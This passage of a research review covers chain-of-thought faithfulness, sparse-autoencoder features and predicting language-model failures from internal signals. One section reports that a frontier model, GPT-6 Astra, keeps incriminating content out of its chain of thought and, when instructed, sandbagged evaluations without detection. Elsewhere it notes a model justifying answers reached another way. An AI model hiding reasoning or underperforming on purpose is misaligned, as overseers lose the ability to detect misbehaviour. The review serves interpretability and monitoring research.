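Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, its written reasoning includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the researchers change the second 511 to 611, a model that uses this number should next write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model wrote the number that matched the edit only 39.3% of the time, which would suggest that the model doesn't use much of its written reasoning.

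The results for the step that adds the tens point to a different conclusion:

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the next sum matched the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Second 511, with attention patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Second 511, with attention patterns from normal runs | 73.3% |
| Both | 100% |

When Kang and colleagues forced the model to attend as it does in normal runs, it followed the edit far more often. A control that used attention patterns from edited runs shows that freezing attention alone doesn't have this effect. The researchers conclude that the model detects the error and shifts its attention away from the edited number.

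The last row, where both copies of 511 are changed, is even stronger evidence. The model followed the text every time, although "111 + 400 = 611" is wrong. When only one copy is changed, the chain contradicts itself, and the answer depends on how the model resolves the conflict. Similarly, at the end of the chain, changing one of the last two copies of the total never altered the answer, but changing both did so in 99.2% of runs. For this task, a single edit mostly measures how the model handles a contradiction.

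When the researchers let the model continue writing after an edit, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 chains they read. In 13.3% it continued from the wrong number but still gave the right total, as in "598 + 3 = 601. So the sum is 901?" In another 10% it invented a step to get back to the right total, turning 252 + 175 into "252 + 500 − 325". In these last two groups, the model was clearly justifying an answer it had reached some other way. The open corrections are less clear, since the model may have detected the error only because it already had the total.

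Makelov and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which a patch activated a dormant pathway and made an unused component look important. Here, an edit makes a number that the model normally uses look unimportant. Resampling is less prone to this problem because the model wrote all the alternative sentences itself. Varying the user's hint, as Lindsey and colleagues did, also lets the model run normally.

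The experiments cover simple sums and mostly one model, but they suggest a better way to test the triangle problem. The written chain shows where the model uses CB′, which is hard to find in its vectors. Researchers could change every mention of CB′ to 720/7 and check whether the answer becomes 4,499. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) also uses interventions with a known target answer, which are more informative than counting how often the answer gets worse.

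### Features that respond to the style of reasoning

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represent reasoning itself. They usually pick features that are more active on chains of thought than on other text. But chains of thought also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let me", so a feature could score highly by detecting those. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens.

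They took 1,000 texts each from a set of worked mathematics problems, a set of general questions with written reasoning, and ordinary web text. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in each text and computed

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The candidates were the 100 features with the highest d. Different combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset gave 22 configurations. In the 14 main ones, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, so these features do distinguish the two kinds of text.

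Ma and colleagues next found the words and short phrases that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into the web text. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't activate just because "wait" was added to a recipe. Yet between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration became significantly more active. Some of these effects were small, and each feature was classified by the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. In the main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed large effects.

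For the candidate features that passed, Ma and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects and write two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature to more than half its highest level on the original chains. The other was a rewrite of those chains that kept the reasoning but brought the feature below a twentieth of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. The researchers tested 248 features this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. They classed 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

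They also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favour such phrases. In their simplified model, the penalty that keeps features sparse shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a phrase that always produces an activation of 1 in one direction still has an activation of 0.8 after the penalty. Reasoning that takes many forms might spread the same total squared activation over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each, and the penalty would set all of them to zero.

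These results undermine the claim that a feature represents reasoning if it is more active on reasoning text. They also weaken conclusions from steering, since boosting a feature for the word "wait" can lengthen a chain of thought without improving the reasoning. In a small test, boosting three candidate features left accuracy on two benchmarks unchanged or lowered it, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. The boost was strong and may simply have disrupted the model.

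Despite these findings, models could still represent reasoning internally, either across many features or in a non-linear form. The findings also aren't evidence against features that have a narrower meaning and have been tested causally, such as those for Texas. The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict, because a single feature has to respond to every phrasing of the reasoning and to no imitation of it. It would help to know how many well-established features, such as one for a particular country, would pass the same ten rounds.

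### Chains outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning works only on problems like those in training. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the written reasoning shows the intermediate result.

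On combinations of operations from training, the models got 100% of the chains right. After training on every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice, they got the intermediate step of that combination right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. In another test, models trained to shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet and then move the first letter to the end had to do the two operations in the opposite order. They got every answer right and every written step wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model that keeps to the order it was trained on writes NCCYR as the intermediate step instead of PPLEA and still reaches the right answer.

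Some of the other failures say little about reasoning. In the harshest test, the models had never seen one of the operations, and nothing in their training could have told them what its name meant. The paper's theorem doesn't prove that chains must fail either. It states that

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small sampling term

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test data differ from the training data. This limits how large the error can be, not how small. For a combination that never appears in training, Δ is 1, and the limit of at least 2B is higher than any possible error.

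The software blogger Sean Goedecke objects that Zhao and colleagues trained a tiny transformer of about 600,000 parameters. They partly answer this in the current version of the paper, where they report similar behaviour in models they trained with up to 3 billion parameters, and the same trends in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the study's data.

The models' narrow training matters as well as their size. Training on three combinations of two operations does little to favour a general rule for combining them, whereas a large model's training covers an enormous variety of procedures. Adding new data at a ratio of just 0.00015 was enough for the models to learn an unseen combination quickly, so they may have lacked very little. Written steps can also carry over to new inputs. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write down each state, and it stayed accurate on longer sequences.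 The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are good evidence that a chain of thought doesn't by itself make a narrow strategy general, but much weaker evidence about how far the chains of frontier models generalise.

### Frontier chains that are harder to monitor

For closed models, the written chain of thought may be the only evidence of the mechanism, and outsiders may not see all of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from what it writes. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

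Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to hide something, so it doesn't show that Astra's chains on mathematics problems are unfaithful. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. But a model that can control what it writes can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Such techniques may become more necessary, because Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers and that several safety experts fear later models will take this method further, until people can no longer read their reasoning steps.

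## Predicting from internal signals which answers will fail

If researchers understand how a model reaches its answers, they should be able to predict when it will get one wrong. The model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, can also help predict errors and is much easier to measure. Anyone who can see the output distribution can compute it without knowing the mechanism, so interpretability helps with prediction only if it does better than confidence.

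Most of this research predicts whether an answer the model has already given is right. It is harder to predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly would still be right if the problem were changed. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge aims to test this second kind of prediction.

### Checking whether the model still computes the variable

Huang and colleagues predict failures from a causal variable in an algorithm that earlier research had found. In the task with Mary and John, this variable is the position, first or second, of the name that appears only once, and the algorithm outputs the name in that position. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still computes this variable when the question changes.

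1. Take ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the part of the residual stream that holds the variable.
2. Copy the contents of that part from the model's run on the new question into its run on an ordinary one, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should now be.
3. Repeat this with many ordinary questions. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

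One of their changes replaces common American names with those of Chinese poets. Suppose Li Bai and Du Fu are at work, Du Fu gives away a book, and the model answers that Li Bai receives it. If the model computed that the answer is the first name, copying that stored value into a story where Anna and Tom are at work and Anna gives something away should change the answer from "Tom" to "Anna". If such swaps succeed in 19 of 20 ordinary stories, the score is 0.95 and "Li Bai" is probably right. If the model was only guessing, the stored value won't change the answers to the other stories in a consistent way.

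The score shows whether the model computed a clear value, which may still be the wrong one. If the model had clearly computed "second" and answered "Du Fu", the swaps would be consistent with that answer, and it would score high. Researchers can avoid this by taking the expected value from the question instead of the model's answer, as the paper mentions, but then they already know the right answer and don't need to predict whether the model found it.

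Their other method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no swaps. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the residual stream on ordinary questions. The score for a new question is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value. In the price-tag task, for example, a probability of 0.98 for "above the lower bound" suggests that the model computed the check properly, while 0.55 suggests that it didn't. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs wrong answers to train on, which helps when failures are rare.

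### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The five tasks were the names and price-tag tasks, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and pretending not to know the Harry Potter books. They changed each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what it had to do. The table gives the AUC for four of the ten changes, using the best of four versions of confidence and the better of two versions of counterfactual simulation.

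| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| An extra exam option stating that A is correct | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter question reworded | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84%, apparently meaning percentage points of AUC.

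On unchanged questions, the advantage was smaller or absent. Confidence predicted the exam answers slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 against 0.79), and on the price-tag task an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt did best, with an AUC of 0.96. But that probe's AUC dropped to 0.63 when the currency changed. On the names task, rewording the question cut its AUC from 0.82 to 0.44, worse than guessing. The probe had itself learned a brittle strategy, which its results on unchanged questions could not have revealed.

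A more detailed experiment suggests that knowing the mechanism is useful when the model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide. Before asking for a city's country, the researchers showed the model two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% of its answers right, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The examples may have led the model to repeat "Suriname" with unwarranted confidence.

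This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can predict failures that confidence misses. However, the method needs a known algorithm, and researchers had already worked one out for each of these tasks. A partial algorithm can be enough, since the one for exam questions covers only how the model picks an option, not the law or algebra involved. But the gain there was also small. For most olympiad problems, nobody has even a partial account of what the model computes. Circuit stability doesn't need a known algorithm, but it compares groups of questions, so it doesn't predict whether an individual answer will fail.

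Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, but some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted little. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Attention heads that predict a rule they work against

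Conversely, a part of the network can predict behaviour that it doesn't help to produce. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested.

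| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training |
| `()))` | no | no | training |
| `())(` | yes | no | final test only |

Every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the two kinds used in training, but they disagreed sharply on the third kind. Some accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 networks, all with one layer, accepted these strings whenever they began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on the training kinds, because it would accept half of the invalid strings. The researchers suspect that the rule is left over from early training and has no visible effect until the input is unfamiliar.

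They then looked for attention heads that track nesting, using only the kinds of strings that appeared in training. In `())(`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after the third symbol, which breaks the nesting rule. A head counts as tracking nesting if its attention separates such positions from the rest in at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test-only strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had none.

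Li and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on these heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. For one type of nesting head, this made networks follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected. For the more common type, it made them follow the rule more closely, so those heads had been weakening the rule that they predicted. Altering one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a test on familiar inputs would have suggested that attention patterns hardly matter.

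In a second experiment, 79 small language models turned statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't". Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models would get this right, with an AUC of 0.76, but disabling those heads had almost no effect.

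Learning to track nesting may produce both the attention pattern and the rule, without the rule depending on the pattern. Such a signal is useful for prediction as long as the two continue to occur together. In the bracket networks, the presence of a nesting head predicted the rule in new networks with an AUC of 0.85. The number of layers and two other training settings alone predicted it better, with an AUC of 0.95. But for combinations of layer count and weight decay not used to fit the predictor, the settings did little better than chance, at 0.54, while the heads still had an AUC of 0.73.

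These results are consistent with those of Huang and colleagues, whose last-token probe also relied on a correlation but failed when the questions changed. Researchers have to test such correlations on changed inputs to find out whether they still hold. Li and colleagues could do so because they had hundreds of similar networks whose behaviour they could check. It is unclear how to learn such a correlation for a frontier model, because nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of one.

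### Judging written steps from attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to tell correct steps from incorrect ones in a model's written reasoning without reading the steps. They replace the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with transcoders and build an attribution graph for each step. They summarise each graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they influence the output and how densely they connect. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

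The tests covered logical expressions, multi-step arithmetic and GSM8K school problems. The table gives the AUC for classifiers trained on each kind of task and for the best of ten simpler methods. The best simpler method was always a score computed from the output probabilities, although five of the ten used the model's internal states.

| Tested on | Best simpler method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on school problems | Trained on all three |
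|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| School problems | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The graphs clearly helped when the training and test tasks matched. The classifier's inputs include the model's output probability and its entropy, which measures how spread out the output distribution is. Removing these and the other overall statistics lowered the AUC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the gain doesn't come only from measuring the model's confidence.

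The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic predicted errors on school problems less accurately than a simple confidence score, even though those problems also involve arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved this, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error but doesn't recognise kinds it wasn't trained on. This limits its use as a warning of brittleness, since the most important failures are often new.

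Even an AUC of 0.70 leaves many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones in school problems and 37% in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation for everyday checking and offer it as a way to study errors.

In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early, writing 7 * 14 = 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs suggest that the graphs can identify real causes of errors, but two hand-picked cases can't show how often they do.

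A brittle strategy can also produce correct steps. In the triangle with sides 108, 126 and 39, the invented tangent shortcut gives the correct length, so anyone checking its steps against the true values would mark them all correct. Training a classifier to detect wrong steps would therefore not teach it to flag this shortcut.

### Uncertainty over the course of an answer

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, get similar results without looking for a mechanism. At each token of the written reasoning, they measure uncertainty in three ways:

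entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary
commitment = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose
sensitivity = |∇p|², the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to the model's weights

If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. If it gives one token a probability of 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01. The sensitivity estimates how much p would change if training had produced slightly different weights. The researchers also compute all three measures for the final answer at each point in the reasoning. They summarise each of the six resulting curves by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer is right.

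Grünefeld and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.78, which they present as an improvement on the 0.70 that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. But one figure is for complete answers and the other is for single steps. A long solution gives the classifier much more information than a single step does, and one bad step doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

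The method achieved an AUC of up to 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. A school problem may not need many more tokens than that, so this may not give much early warning. On ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems, the method worked about as well for Llama-3.1-8B, but it was close to guessing for the two smallest non-reasoning models.

Wrong answers generally come with higher uncertainty throughout the reasoning, but other warning signs vary between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty follows a straight line more closely when the answer is right, while the opposite is true of the models trained to reason. The paper is inconsistent about whether uncertainty falls more steeply for right or wrong answers, but its detailed results mostly show a steeper fall for right answers.

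The most interesting result for brittleness is that the final answer's sensitivity was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers are closer to the training data, even though the steps leading to them are less familiar. A model that falls back on a familiar answer would produce this pattern. The evidence is indirect because the link between sensitivity and familiarity depends on approximations that the researchers can't fully check.

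They compared variants of a problem only once, using a pair of GSM-Symbolic questions with different names and dice. In both, the model calculated probabilities of 50% and 25% and had to say how much more likely the first event was. It answered one question with the difference, 25%, which the answer key accepts, and the other with the ratio, 200%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding level where it settled on the ratio. But both readings are reasonable, so the rise may reflect an unclear question rather than a brittle strategy.

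*TrAC* (2026), a later method, adds a consistency check. After the model has finished, it prompts the model again for a short answer and tests whether the two answers agree. It combines the result with token probabilities and a profile of the reasoning. Like the uncertainty curves, the method can warn of a wrong answer but doesn't identify how the model reached it.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

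In the challenge, which is part of the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Štefánik and colleagues give entrants a problem X, a model M that solves it, and a type of change Δ, such as rewording. The entrant's program has to predict whether M will still be right after the change, which none of these studies directly tests. Detecting wrong answers isn't enough, because every original answer is correct.

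The organisers define success in three ways. In the text of their paper, the model must be right on all variants, whereas their formula requires only that it doesn't get a majority of them wrong. On the competition's website, Štefánik and colleagues describe a third version, in which each problem comes with one of two models. The "robust" model has passed all their checks, and the "spurious" one relies on at least one pattern that they have confirmed to be misleading. The organisers plan to drop unclear cases, which should make the first two definitions agree more often. The website's version matters more, because a program could score well by recognising the model instead of examining how it solved the problem.

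The problems come from AIMO and Japanese and American competitions, with 150 for training and 30 for the final test. With at least eight models, there are roughly 1,200 training examples and 240 test examples. Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities and "any other black-box statistics". They may not train on extra labelled data for the types of change in the final validation set. Their programs run without internet access and have an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, where it is practical to train sparse autoencoders or transcoders. Entries are ranked by accuracy, and the organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

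So far, they have reported two baselines for one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, on a sample of the validation data:

| Method | Accuracy | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | |
| Probe on the last token of the problem | up to 58.37% | ±7.5 |
| Classifier using uncertainty during the reasoning | up to 69.23% | ±10.13 |

The probe beats guessing by only slightly more than the spread in its results. The organisers also report results for the best of several classifiers and for the probe's best layer, which tends to make both figures better than they would be on new data. The uncertainty classifier, based on the method of Grünefeld and colleagues, seems to detect a real signal, but its exact accuracy is unclear.

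The probe reads one vector from before the model has written anything, whereas the uncertainty classifier uses the entire solution, so the classifier's lead doesn't show that confidence is more informative than the model's internals. On an olympiad problem, the model may not choose between a general method and a shortcut until thousands of tokens into its solution. A fairer comparison would give a probe the vectors from the same steps the classifier uses.

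The final test may not reliably detect small differences either. With 240 independent examples, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But the examples come from only 30 problems, and if the models tend to fail on the same ones, the margin could be closer to 17 points. The organisers plan to estimate the margin by resampling individual examples, which would understate it. They would need to resample whole problems instead.

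### What a high score would prove

A program could do well in the challenge by estimating how hard each problem is for the model. A model that barely solves a problem will be less confident and will probably also fail on more of the variants, even if its method is sound. The organisers intend to leave out problems that the model doesn't solve reliably, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Confidence also doesn't predict every failure, because a model that has memorised an answer, or uses a shortcut that works only in some cases, can be confident and still fail on the next variant.

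The rules also seem to allow a much simpler approach. A program could reword the problem, run the model on each version and count how often the answer changes. It wouldn't need an answer key, because the original answer is correct and most of the changes preserve it. This would be a sensible way to choose a reliable model, and an hour on eight processors might allow quite a few attempts. But it is another behavioural test, so we would learn nothing about the mechanism from a high score.

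The organisers could test whether an entry detects more than a problem's difficulty by comparing its predictions for the same problem and model under different changes. An uncertainty score from the original solution is the same for every change, but knowledge of the mechanism should allow predictions specific to each one. For example, a model that uses the tangent shortcut should still solve the triangle problem if someone renames the points, but should answer 699 instead of 6,997 if the sides become 100, 120 and 40.

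This comparison needs problems that a model still solves after some changes but not after others, and there may not be many. In one of the organisers' hand-picked examples, Qwen3.5 did worse under all four listed changes. If most problems are like that, an entry could predict nearly every label correctly without identifying why the model fails.
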